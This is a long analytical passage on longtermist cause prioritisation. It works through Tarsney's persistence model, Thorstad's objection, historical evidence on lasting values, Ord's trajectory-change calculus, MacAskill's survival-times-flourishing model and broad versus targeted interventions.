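If humanity stays on Earth, the safety grant is better only if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 80 million years. If humanity settles the stars, the grant is better even if they happen once in 7,400 years. The two columns diverge so quickly because the number of stars an expanding civilization has reached grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴, so over much of the range, a cancellation rate ten times lower makes the grant ten thousand times more valuable.

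The first column of results depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimism about what $1 million can achieve. If the safety grant reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and future life on Earth were a hundred times as valuable as it is now, it would be the better grant even with a cancelling event about every 170 years.

Nobody knows the rate, and Tarsney shows that our uncertainty favours the long-term option. Suppose we are 99% sure that an effect will last only 1,000 years on average, but give it a 1% chance of lasting a million. Its expected duration is then about 11,000 years, most of which comes from the 1% chance. Tarsney argues that we should give space settlement at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, give at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of one in a million or less. These chances alone make the safety grant about 47 times as good as the health grant, even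 if the rate is otherwise 1 in 1,000. But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million scenario and on the grant making a difference, which is also very unlikely. Tarsney worries about this, as Beckstead worried about long shots in general.

### Why reforms may fade sooner than survival

Tarsney thinks later events probably cancel the effects of institutional reforms and changes in values at a higher rate than they cancel the effects of ensuring survival. A reform is easier to reverse than extinction, and if we fail to achieve the reform now, somebody else may do so later.

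Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization is 1 in 100,000 each year. If we adopt a good constitution, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will overthrow it. If we don't, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a later generation will adopt it anyway. These three rates add up to about 0.003 a year, so the effect of adopting the constitution now lasts about 330 years. The effect of preventing extinction now lasts about 100,000 years. For a reform's effects to last nearly as long, it must be both hard to reverse and unlikely to happen otherwise.

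The things that matter most may also be hard to fix in place. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, a talk for effective altruists, Tarsney (2019) points out that he could carve his initials deep into a rock in an empty field and be fairly confident that they would still be there in a thousand years, because nobody cares enough to remove them. People do care about constitutions and moral codes, so they will keep trying to change them. He offers this only as an idea worth exploring, and it has exceptions, since people who care about an institution may also work hard to preserve it.

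Tarsney distinguishes this practical obstacle from our ignorance. Perhaps many reforms would last if we designed them properly, with a constitution strong enough to resist a temporary majority and flexible enough to survive new circumstances, but we may not know which ones. He thinks ignorance is the more serious problem, because someone who knew the chances of every possible consequence could probably find some way to improve the far future. For example, they could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. But he said in the talk that there is essentially no evidence that people can make accurate and interesting predictions more than a century ahead.

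### Survival is also exposed

Preventing a nuclear war in this century does not make survival permanent. An engineered plague could still kill everyone in the next century, and the earlier success would then no longer make a difference. A positive event can also cancel the benefit of survival, because if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and built its own civilization. Tarsney thinks such replacements would happen less than once in a million years, so later catastrophes are the main concern. The most pessimistic academic estimate he found was a 50% chance that humanity would not survive the century. If that level of risk continued, we could expect to last only about 145 years.

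The philosopher David Thorstad developed this point into an objection to the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). Suppose that every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of a final catastrophe. If humanity gets through the present century, then that century and everything after it have an expected value of *v*/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through it by *fr*. The gain is therefore

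*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

On Thorstad's assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk for a century does not depend on how high the risk is. Eliminating it for that century is worth one century of civilization, and reducing it by a tenth is worth ten years. A higher risk means that there is more danger to remove but also less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. A high risk is therefore not in itself a reason to spend more on reducing it, though people who think the risk is high often treat it as one.

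In Beckstead's comparison, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk was a hundred times better than doubling the value of the present century. If the risk is a constant 20% a century, the same reduction is worth a millionth of five centuries, or a little over four hours, and doubling the value of this century would be as good as removing all of its existential risk.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when it is powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise or dispersed enough to be safe. If so, getting through the dangerous period gives us a very long future. But to restore Beckstead's figure of 10 billion expected years, the later risk has to fall to about one in a hundred million per century. The dangerous period must also be fairly short. If it lasted twenty centuries with a 20%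 risk in each, we would have only about a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen after getting through this one.

Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a large and rapid fall. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are probably among the smaller risks. Tarsney agrees, and adds that spreading out gives much less protection against engineered pathogens or hostile artificial intelligence. He also notes that people could hardly have imagined most of today's main risks a century ago, so we may discover new ones even as we deal with these. Tarsney still considers the time of perils plausible, and his model begins a thousand years from now, when the most dangerous period may be over.

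The reply that the danger might pass seems stronger to me than the reply that it will. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall quickly to one in a hundred million per century, Beckstead's small reduction is worth about 100 years in expectation. That is as good as doubling the value of this century, but a hundredth of what he claimed. The case for preventing extinction then still holds, although it depends mainly on a scenario that we think probably won't happen.

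Thorstad's objection brings smaller trajectory changes much closer in value to preventing extinction. In the example of the constitution, suppose that civilization-ending catastrophes happen at a rate of 1 in 500 a year, or about 18% a century. The effect of preventing extinction would then last 500 years, and the effect of adopting the constitution would last 200. The first lasts 2.5 times as long as the second, down from about 300 times. The objection doesn't favour smaller trajectory changes over existing ways of doing good, because extinction would end the benefits of those changes too.

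### What the historical record can tell us

Nobody has observed a civilization for a million years, so evidence about persistence has to come from much shorter periods. The QWERTY keyboard became the standard example after the economic historian Paul David published *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* in 1985. David argued that typists learned the layout because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought the machines because typists knew the layout. As a result, he argued, QWERTY's early lead grew until a better design could no longer displace it. He thought August Dvorak's keyboard of the 1930s was a better design, and cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their returning to full-time work.

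Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found it unconvincing. The Navy had compared its two groups of typists in ways that favoured Dvorak's layout, and Dvorak, who was a naval officer at the time, seems to have been involved in the tests. In a later study for the US government, ten typists who switched to his keyboard needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they continued training alongside typists who had stayed with QWERTY, the QWERTY group improved faster.

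QWERTY has lasted for about a century and a half, but people disagree about whether it has lasted despite being worse than the alternatives. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, people keep the layout because the alternatives are hardly any better, so it is not an example of a harmful mistake that became permanent. This would fit the earlier argument that the standards hardest to replace may be the ones that do the least harm.

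Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found evidence that values, which matter more than keyboard layouts, can also persist for much longer. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), they studied more than 300 German towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and in the early twentieth century. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. Nearly six hundred years later, in the 1920s, towns with a medieval pogrom were about six times as likely to have a pogrom as towns without one. They also gave more votes to the Nazi Party and deported more of their Jewish residents.

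The design is clever because the plague put all these towns under similar pressure at about the same time. But only around twenty towns in the sample had a pogrom in the 1920s, so that result depends on a small number of events. The link was also weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. That suggests local attitudes last longest where few people arrive or leave, and we should not expect most future societies to be like that.

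Morgan Kelly raised a more general statistical problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Places near each other tend to be alike in many ways, so a hundred neighbouring towns don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If a researcher treats them as independent, two unrelated variables can seem strongly connected just because both vary smoothly from region to region. Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise that had a similar geographical pattern. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical data did.

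This is a serious problem for the literature, but it doesn't show that values never persist. Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns with others nearby, which reduces the risk of mistaking a regional pattern for a local one. Some of the best evidence comes from DNA rather than this kind of regression. The geneticist David Reich found that some groups in India have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years, with less than 1% of marriages in each generation being to outsiders. A social rule must have kept these groups apart while kingdoms, religions and languages changed around them.

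### MacAskill's test and the abolition of slavery

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes persistence as one of three factors for assessing the long-term value of bringing about a state of affairs. Significance is how much better the state of affairs makes the world while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depended on what people did rather than coming about anyway. He multiplies the three, so a change that scores close to zero on any of them has little long-term value.

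His main historical case is the abolition of slavery. This change was clearly significant, since most large societies in recorded history practised slavery in some form and today no country permits it by law. Abolition has also been fairly persistent, although Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century.

It is difficult to tell whether a change would have happened anyway. MacAskill draws on historians who reject the idea that slavery was bound to end because industrial economies had no use for slaves. Britain's slave colonies were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When it ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The Netherlands was also a rich trading nation, but it had no comparable popular movement and kept slavery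 in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. MacAskill gives much of the credit for abolition to a campaign that began with a few Quakers. He thinks it quite plausible that without such a campaign slavery would still be widespread today, though he acknowledges that historians disagree.

Suppose that abolition lasts for a million years. If it would have happened 200 years later without the campaign, the campaigners gained 200 years of freedom for a vast number of people. That is one of the greatest achievements in history, but it doesn't affect the rest of the million years. If slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, they gained all of them. The importance of abolition for the far future therefore depends almost entirely on what would have happened without the campaign, which is also what we have the least evidence about. Tarsney models this with positive cancelling events.

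Even if we settled the question for abolition, we could infer very little about a million years from two centuries of persistence. Suppose a value has survived for 600 years, and the chance that such a value disappears in any given year is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. At the first rate, the chance of surviving that long is about 55%. At the second, it is over 99.9%. Survival is less than twice as likely at the second rate, so observing it should barely change how likely we think each rate is. But the value has essentially no chance of lasting another million years at the first rate, and a 37% chance at the second.

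Our examples are also a biased sample, since historians study antisemitism and caste partly because they lasted, and most of what people believed in 1348 left no measurable trace. The rates may also change. More trade and migration would probably make local customs disappear faster than they did in medieval Germany, but other developments could slow change a great deal. Many regimes have ended because a ruler died and his successor wanted something else. That would no longer happen if the ruler could live indefinitely or leave his power to a machine that would pursue the same aims.

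## Comparing survival with a better future in numbers

Beckstead had no numbers for comparing smaller trajectory changes with preventing extinction, but later authors developed two methods. Toby Ord worked out what different changes to humanity's trajectory would be worth, and Forethought's *Better Futures* series multiplies the chance that humanity survives by how good the future will be if it does. Both methods need inputs that nobody knows, but they make it much clearer which unknowns matter.

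### Four changes to a curve

In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord writes *v*(*t*) for the value humanity achieves per year at time *t*. The present is *t* = 0, and humanity's end is *t* = τ. The total value of the future, *V*, is the area under the curve between those two dates, which is the average height *v̄* times the duration:

*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄*τ.

This only makes sense if we can assign value to particular times and add it up, much as Beckstead's Period Independence requires. The height of the curve can reflect inequality or average well-being at a given time. It can't represent the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, because on that view the value of one century depends on all the others.

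Suppose humanity lasts a million years, and the value of a year rises at a constant rate from 1 today to 9 at the end. The average is 5, so the future is worth as much as 5 million years like the present one.

Ord describes four ways to change such a curve.

- An *advancement* shifts it to the left, so that humanity reaches every later level a little sooner. This is what Beckstead called speeding up development.
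- A *speed-up* compresses it horizontally, so that progress is permanently faster. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101.
- A *gain* raises it by the same amount at every time. Saving a species from extinction might be a gain, if the value of having the species is proportional to how long it lasts.
- An *enhancement* multiplies its height by the same factor at every time. An example is a lasting improvement in values that makes every future year 1% better.

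The formulas for the first two are approximations that hold for small changes.

| Change | New curve | Value added if the end date stays the same | Value added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | *v*(*t* + δ*t*) | (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) δ*t* | −*v*(0) δ*t* |
| Speed-up | *v*(γₜ*t*) | (*v*(τ) − *v̄*)(1 − 1/γₜ) τ | −*v̄*(1 − 1/γₜ) τ |
| Gain | *v*(*t*) + δ*v* | τ δ*v* | does not apply |
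| Enhancement | γᵥ*v*(*t*) | (γᵥ − 1) *v̄*τ | does not apply |

The first formula comes from what a one-year advancement changes when the end date is fixed. Humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level. Everything in between still happens, but a year earlier. On the straight-line curve, the advancement is worth 9 − 1 = 8 present years.

A speed-up of one part in a million also frees up one year at the end, worth 9. But it shortens every period slightly, so humanity gives up a year of average value, worth 5, and the net benefit is 4. A gain of a millionth of today's annual value, repeated every year for a million years, adds up to 1. An enhancement of a millionth adds a millionth of the future's total value, which is 5.

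Ord treats a cut in near-term existential risk as multiplying the chance of survival by some factor. Raising that chance from 80% to 81%, for example, multiplies it by 81/80, or 1.0125. The expected value of the future rises by the same factor, so the formula is the same as for an enhancement. Making every future year a millionth better is therefore as good as raising the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value.

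The next table repeats the calculation for a future that lasts a thousand times longer and for one that reaches a much higher level. The end date stays the same in every case. The unit is a year like the present one.

| Change | A million years, rising to 9 | A billion years, rising to 9 | A million years, rising to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 8 | 8 | 998 |
| Speed-up of one millionth | 4 | 4,000 | 499 |
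| Gain of a millionth of today's level | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Enhancement of one millionth | 5 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Survival more likely by one millionth | 5 | 5,000 | 500 |

Advancements become more valuable if the future reaches a higher level of value, but not if it merely lasts longer. The reverse is true of gains. Speed-ups, enhancements and better odds of survival become more valuable in both cases, so they look best to anyone who expects the future to be long and much better than the present.

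Some of the changes in the table are harder to achieve than others. Ord thinks that advancing progress by a whole year might take roughly the effort of everyone alive working for a year, so a realistic project would advance it by days at most. An improvement of one in a million in our chance of survival seems much more achievable to him. If humanity spends most of a million years on a high plateau, that improvement is worth about as much as a one-year advance. This is Bostrom's trade-off *d* = *pT* in a different notation.

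An enhancement that fades early loses nearly all of its value, which is the problem of persistence from the previous section. Ord also points out that many apparent speed-ups are advancements, because somebody else would have made the same breakthrough later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably just brought it forward. Preventing an existential catastrophe avoids most of this problem, since such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

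### When progress also brings the end closer

So far the end date has been fixed, as it would be if humanity lasted until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers what happens if progress causes the end. Suppose some technology inevitably kills everyone soon after its discovery. If all progress happens a year sooner, so does that discovery. Humanity still skips a year at today's level, but it no longer gets an extra year at the end to make up for it.

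On the straight-line curve, the advancement then loses 1 instead of gaining 8. If later years are vastly better than ours, losing one year like the present hardly matters, and the advancement is worth almost nothing either way. The speed-up in the first column loses 5.

Ord concludes that we don't know enough about how humanity will end to rely on the usual case for advancing progress. But uncertainty about the end date reduces the expected value of an advancement without necessarily making it negative. If the end has an even chance of moving, the advancement on our curve has an expected value of (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5. The expected value is negative only if that chance is above 8/9.

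A bigger worry is that faster progress could make a catastrophe more likely as well as sooner. On this curve, an extra risk of two in a million would lose 10 years, more than the 8 that the advancement could gain. Ord notes that an advancement might instead let humanity skip the risk it would have faced in the coming year, as Beckstead assumed in his calculation about nuclear war. The advancement would then be worthwhile as long as the skipped risk was greater than about one in 5 million, even if the end came a year sooner. Ord therefore suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

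### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses only two quantities. *S* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing. *F* is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then

*S* × *F*.

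To illustrate, he sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain without changing *F* would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk alone but ensuring that any surviving civilization achieved the best feasible future would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would be as good as eliminating the risk entirely.

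Ord's result helps explain why the ratio is so large. A percentage increase in *S* is worth the same as the same percentage increase in *F*, because each multiplies the value of the whole future. But *S* can grow only by a quarter before it reaches 1, while *F* can grow tenfold.

### Why the ratio does not settle the priority

The ratio of 36 compares fully solving one problem with fully solving the other, and no one can do either. When Beckstead compared extinction with worse institutions, he pointed out that the bigger problem is not necessarily the higher priority, because extra effort on it may achieve less.

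In MacAskill's example, removing 1% of the risk of not surviving is worth 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, the same as removing 1/3,600 of the shortfall in flourishing. If the same money could remove only 1/10,000 of the shortfall, spending it on survival would do nearly three times as much good.

Completely solving non-flourishing is also a strange idea. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile, so raising *F* to 1 would mean guaranteeing a future so good that we now give it about a 1 in 10,000 chance. If people could at most double *F* to 0.2, the possible gain would be 0.08, four times the gain from perfect survival.

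Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) therefore also considers neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem already receives, and tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. It roughly estimates that work on flourishing has about 100 times the scale of work on survival and is 10 to 100 times as neglected, but is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out.

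Taken literally, these figures would make extra work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as extra work on survival. The supplement concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill says he isn't confident that flourishing should come first. That caution makes sense only if the tractability estimate could be far too optimistic.

The argument that improving the future is more neglected than survival starts from how much people want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them. People should act on some of that willingness as the dangers become more obvious, but there is no similar demand for making good use of distant galaxies.

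A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), the post that launched the series, pointed out that survival could remain neglected even if nearly everyone involved wants to live. Dangerous technology creates a collective action problem, since a company that holds back can't stop its rivals from going ahead.

The lack of demand for flourishing makes it less tractable as well as neglected. Warning people about a danger to their lives is probably easier than making them care about something they have never cared about. A company or a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rights for digital minds or rules for settling space require laws, and often treaties. Some of these questions will also arise only after technology has changed a great deal, so early work on them is more likely to turn out irrelevant.

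Forethought gives several reasons for optimism and puts the most weight on two. Work on engineered pandemics and risks from AI also looked hopeless a decade earlier, until researchers clarified the problems and founded organizations to work on them. Early work can also help by building a field, so that skilled people are ready once it becomes clearer what to do. A more general reason is that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% would take about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in resources. Few problems should be much less tractable than that unless they have no solution, like building a perpetual motion machine.

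The history of work on pandemics and AI is encouraging, but it consists of only two successful cases. Those cases show only that a field can learn to make progress on near-term dangers, where some of the results are visible. The claim that tractability varies little is less convincing for changes that must last millions of years. If later events cancel most reforms, a reform might work exactly as planned and still contribute almost nothing to *F*, so this kind of work could be far less tractable than an ordinary difficult problem.

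### How much depends on S and F

Other values can give very different ratios. The first four rows of the table use values from Forethought, and the last three are further illustrations.

| *S* | *F* | Perfect survival adds | Perfect flourishing adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
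| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

In his launch post, MacAskill cited forecasts that put the risk of extinction this century at 1% to 4%, and Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk. A commenter who works full-time on AI safety replied that these estimates were far too optimistic, because people become more pessimistic the longer they study the problem. Others suspected a selection effect, in which people who already think AI is dangerous choose to work on it.

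This dispute affects the ratio less than one might expect. The argument only requires *S* to be higher than *F*, and even if humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, the ratio is 9 when *F* is 0.1. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. It also fails for someone who expects surviving civilizations to converge on a near-best future, as in the last row. His case for a low *F* is therefore at least as important as his estimate of *S*.

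The boundary between *S* and *F* creates another difficulty. Forethought counts a future as "near-0" if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, and it counts anything this century that essentially guarantees such a future as a failure to survive. But if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a permanent utopia confined to the Milky Way falls far below that threshold. Locking in that utopia this century would then count as a failure to survive, even though everyone in it would be alive and happy. Someone who holds this view of value therefore can't estimate *S* from extinction forecasts alone. Forethought acknowledges a similar oddity in its series, where some coups and AI takeovers lower *S* while others lower *F*.

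Several commenters objected that surviving this century is not enough, because humanity could easily die out in the next. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving the later centuries, the two gains fall from 0.02 and 0.72 to 0.01 and 0.36, and the ratio is still 36. This is right if we can't affect the later risks, as the model assumes. If we can, reducing them is a third option that might be better than either. MacAskill thinks such work would mostly resemble work on flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser, but one commenter argued that settling other planets would do more.

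Multiplying *S* by *F* also leaves out that dangerous worlds may be worse in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the badly run one has an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But 95% of the catastrophes occur in the badly run world, so the average *F* in a rescued world is 1.9%. Perfect survival then adds 0.0038 instead of 0.02, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

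Whether real worlds follow this pattern is uncertain. One commenter suggested that competition makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so a risky world might have better prospects than a safe one under a single ruler. MacAskill doubted that the past benefits of competition would carry over to a world with very advanced AI, but said he was torn.

### If the future could be worse than nothing

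The model assumes that *F*, the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, is positive, but some of those futures may contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose that, given survival, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.8. *F* is then 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, the same as in MacAskill's example. If we could turn the terrible futures into empty ones worth 0, without making any good future better, *F* would rise to 0.18 and the expected value of the future would rise by 0.064, over three times the gain from perfect survival.

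If the terrible futures were worth −3.2 instead, *F* would be −0.14, and raising *S* from 0.8 to 1 would lower the expected value of the future by 0.028. Raising *F* would still be good, but this would have to be done by adding value, as one of Ord's gains does, because multiplying a negative total by a factor greater than 1 makes it more negative.

Expected *F* might also be negative in the worlds where we prevent a catastrophe, even though it is positive overall. If *F* in the two-world example were 22% for the well-run world and −2% for the badly run one, the average would still be 10%, but the expected *F* after a rescue would be −0.8%. A footnote in the Forethought series says that averting an existential catastrophe could then be bad even in the view of someone who thinks the future as a whole is better than extinction.

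Treating this as a reason to endanger humanity would be a terrible mistake. Almost every moral view forbids that, and no estimate of *F* is reliable enough to justify it. MacAskill says he doesn't think we should always maximize the good by any means. It is more sensible to work on making the future better, which is worth doing whether *F* is positive or negative.

A commenter on the launch post drew the same conclusion from the possibility that most wild animals have bad lives and that future digital minds will suffer too. MacAskill agreed with the general point but expected wild animals to be a tiny fraction of the future population. The Sun produces about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use it in places where no animal could live.

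Another commenter replied that even if flourishing is a safer goal than survival, particular ways of promoting it may not be safe. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber us, so it might also mean humans lose control of the future. The commenter thought that preventing extinction often seems to be one of the most reliable things we can do.

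In the April 2026 *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant expected future people to be so different from us that the future would be neutral in expectation. *F* would then be zero, and survival would have no expected long-term value unless we also improved what came after. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill suspects that capturing more of the possible good is usually a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because such suffering is so hard to influence, but he is far from certain.

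### A vote on the EA Forum

Before the *Better Futures* series appeared, effective altruists voted on a similar question in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. The statement was that, at least on the margin (for the next unit of effort), "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". According to *Announcing*, Forum users could place their avatars anywhere on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach a comment.

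*Best of*, the organizers' wrap-up, shows what the final vote looked like, but there seems to be no published count. A count would be little evidence of expert opinion anyway, because the voters were self-selected users of one website.

Voters also understood the question differently. MacAskill warned in *Clarifying “Extinction”* that the word would cause confusion, and he distinguished the extinction of *Homo sapiens* from other things people might mean by it. One voter in *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought that work on AI risk was almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, because AI systems would remain even if all humans died. This voter could therefore disagree with the statement and still think that AI risk deserves the most attention. In MacAskill's later model, an AI takeover that leaves the future almost worthless lowers *S*, and much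 of the same work would therefore count as work on survival.

Other voters rejected the choice because a lot of work affects both the chance of survival and the quality of the future. David Manheim raised a more practical doubt in a post that week, about whether increasing the value of futures is tractable.

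## Broad and targeted ways of shaping the future

Many familiar good works, such as improving schools, could shape the far future without specifically aiming to. Better schools might help people avoid a war fifty years from now or write a wiser constitution, or they might have no lasting effect. Beckstead calls an intervention broad if it relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee, and targeted if it aims at a specific effect on the far future or at a fairly narrow class of ripple effects. He puts better education for talented young people near the broad end, stopping an asteroid near the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future in between.

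An engineer who works on asteroid deflection has to assume that asteroids are a real danger, that deflection would work, and that nobody else would deal with the problem in time. A teacher has to assume instead that better-educated people will, on the whole, improve the far future, and by enough to compete with the best targeted projects. Beckstead points out that anyone who accepts his argument about the far future, but still judges good deeds by their ordinary benefits, is betting that this is true. As far as he knew in 2013, nobody was seriously investigating whether it is a good bet.

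If the best opportunities to shape the far future are broad, people who never think about the next million years may already be doing roughly what is best. It would still be worth looking for causes whose long-run benefits are unusually large relative to their proximate benefits. But if the best opportunities are targeted, hardly anyone will find them by accident, and Beckstead's thesis should change what altruists do much more.

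### Many steps or many paths

Effective altruists often contrasted broad interventions with "narrow", or targeted, ones, but they did not always mean the same thing by these terms. In *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, Robert Wiblin (2015), of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists six things people might mean. One is that the path from the action to its effect has many steps, and another is that many different paths lead to the effect. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used "indirect" for the first and kept "broad" for the second. An intervention can have either feature without the other.

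| | Few paths | Many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps | Deflecting an asteroid | Stocking a shelter that would protect people from a war, a plague or an impact |
| Many steps | Training a student who may one day draft one particular treaty | Improving schools |

A plan is less reliable the more steps it needs, but having several paths to the goal makes it more reliable. A plan with five steps that each have an 80% chance of working will succeed about 33% of the time. With three independent paths of this kind, at least one will succeed about 70% of the time. Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of plans with many steps and only one path, because a mistake at any step can ruin the plan. He also thought that direct, narrow plans should meet a higher standard of proof than broad ones, since it is usually easier to find out whether narrow plans work.

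Paths that look separate can still depend on the same step. There may be a hundred ways to improve governments' forecasts, but if better forecasts turned out to do more harm than good, all of them would be harmful. Wiblin thought that people who described their plans as broad or robust usually ignored this kind of uncertainty about later steps. He also noted that most plans are narrow in some places and broad in others. A campaign to reform education, for example, depends on getting one law through parliament but may then do good in many ways.

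The same charity can be broad or narrow, depending on which of its benefits we are counting on. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* uses mosquito nets as its example of a narrow intervention, because they save lives in one way and in three steps: people distribute the nets, hang them up, and are protected from bites. Wiblin lists the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for such nets, as a broad intervention if the goal is to empower people in general. Both classifications are reasonable, because the immediate benefits come by one short path, while any benefits to the far future come by many long ones.

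### Planning for what nobody can predict

Beckstead thinks the best ways to make smaller trajectory changes may be very different from the best ways to reduce existential risk. We can list the largest risks and ask what would reduce each one. Guessing at specific smaller changes would be much less useful, because there are so many possibilities and we often can't tell in advance which will matter. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. In 1787 it was clear that a new American constitution might matter for a long time, but it would have been hard to say exactly what should go into it. Beckstead therefore suggests indirect methods, such as improving education, science, political systems and children's moral upbringing, or spreading humanitarian values.

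A simple model shows how the choice between broad and targeted projects depends on our ability to predict. Suppose the far future depends on how well people handle one challenge, and we don't know which. A targeted project would make them handle one particular challenge 10% better. A broad project that costs the same would make them handle any challenge 0.1% better. The targeted project is better if it has more than a 1% chance of addressing the right challenge, and the broad project is better if the chance is lower.

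However, unpredictability is not enough to make broad work valuable. If we had no idea whether education makes people's later decisions better or worse, its expected effect on them would be zero. In an interview (Wiblin 2017, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*), Beckstead describes a mechanism that avoids this problem. At some point people will make important choices about how to use humanity's resources, and we can try to ensure that they choose well by improving individual judgement or collective decision-making, or by giving people with better values more influence. This requires knowing what good judgement and good values are, but not what the choices will be.

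Beckstead discussed the choice between broad and targeted work with other effective altruists at a weekend gathering on 13 July 2013. In his talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013), he asked whether we should concentrate on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones, according to the abstract. He described his thoughts as preliminary.

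Beckstead's best-known argument for broad approaches is the telephone example from his discussion of infinite value. Someone in 1500 who has read about a telephone in a novel can't usefully draft designs, because he knows almost nothing about how one might work. He would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science.

Beckstead says the story depends on three conditions: later people will want the technology if it is possible, they will be far better at developing it, and there is no very effective way to work on it now. These conditions fit telephones well but extinction badly, because later generations can't deal with a nuclear war that happens before they are born, even if they would have been much better at it.

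The EA Forum entry quotes two other writers who used history in the same way. In 2013 Brian Tomasik imagined an effective altruist in 1800, who would have lacked most of modern economics, physics, biology and probability theory. This person would almost certainly have failed to pick the most important specific issue for later centuries, but he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, good institutions and wisdom would be valuable. In 2014 Gwern Branwen imagined somebody in England in 1500 who wanted to prevent human extinction and spent his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could instead have worked, invested or made scientific discoveries, and so contributed a little to the growth that eventually produced vaccines and space programmes. According to the entry's notes, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar point in 1973, when he asked whether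 Bentham or Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb.

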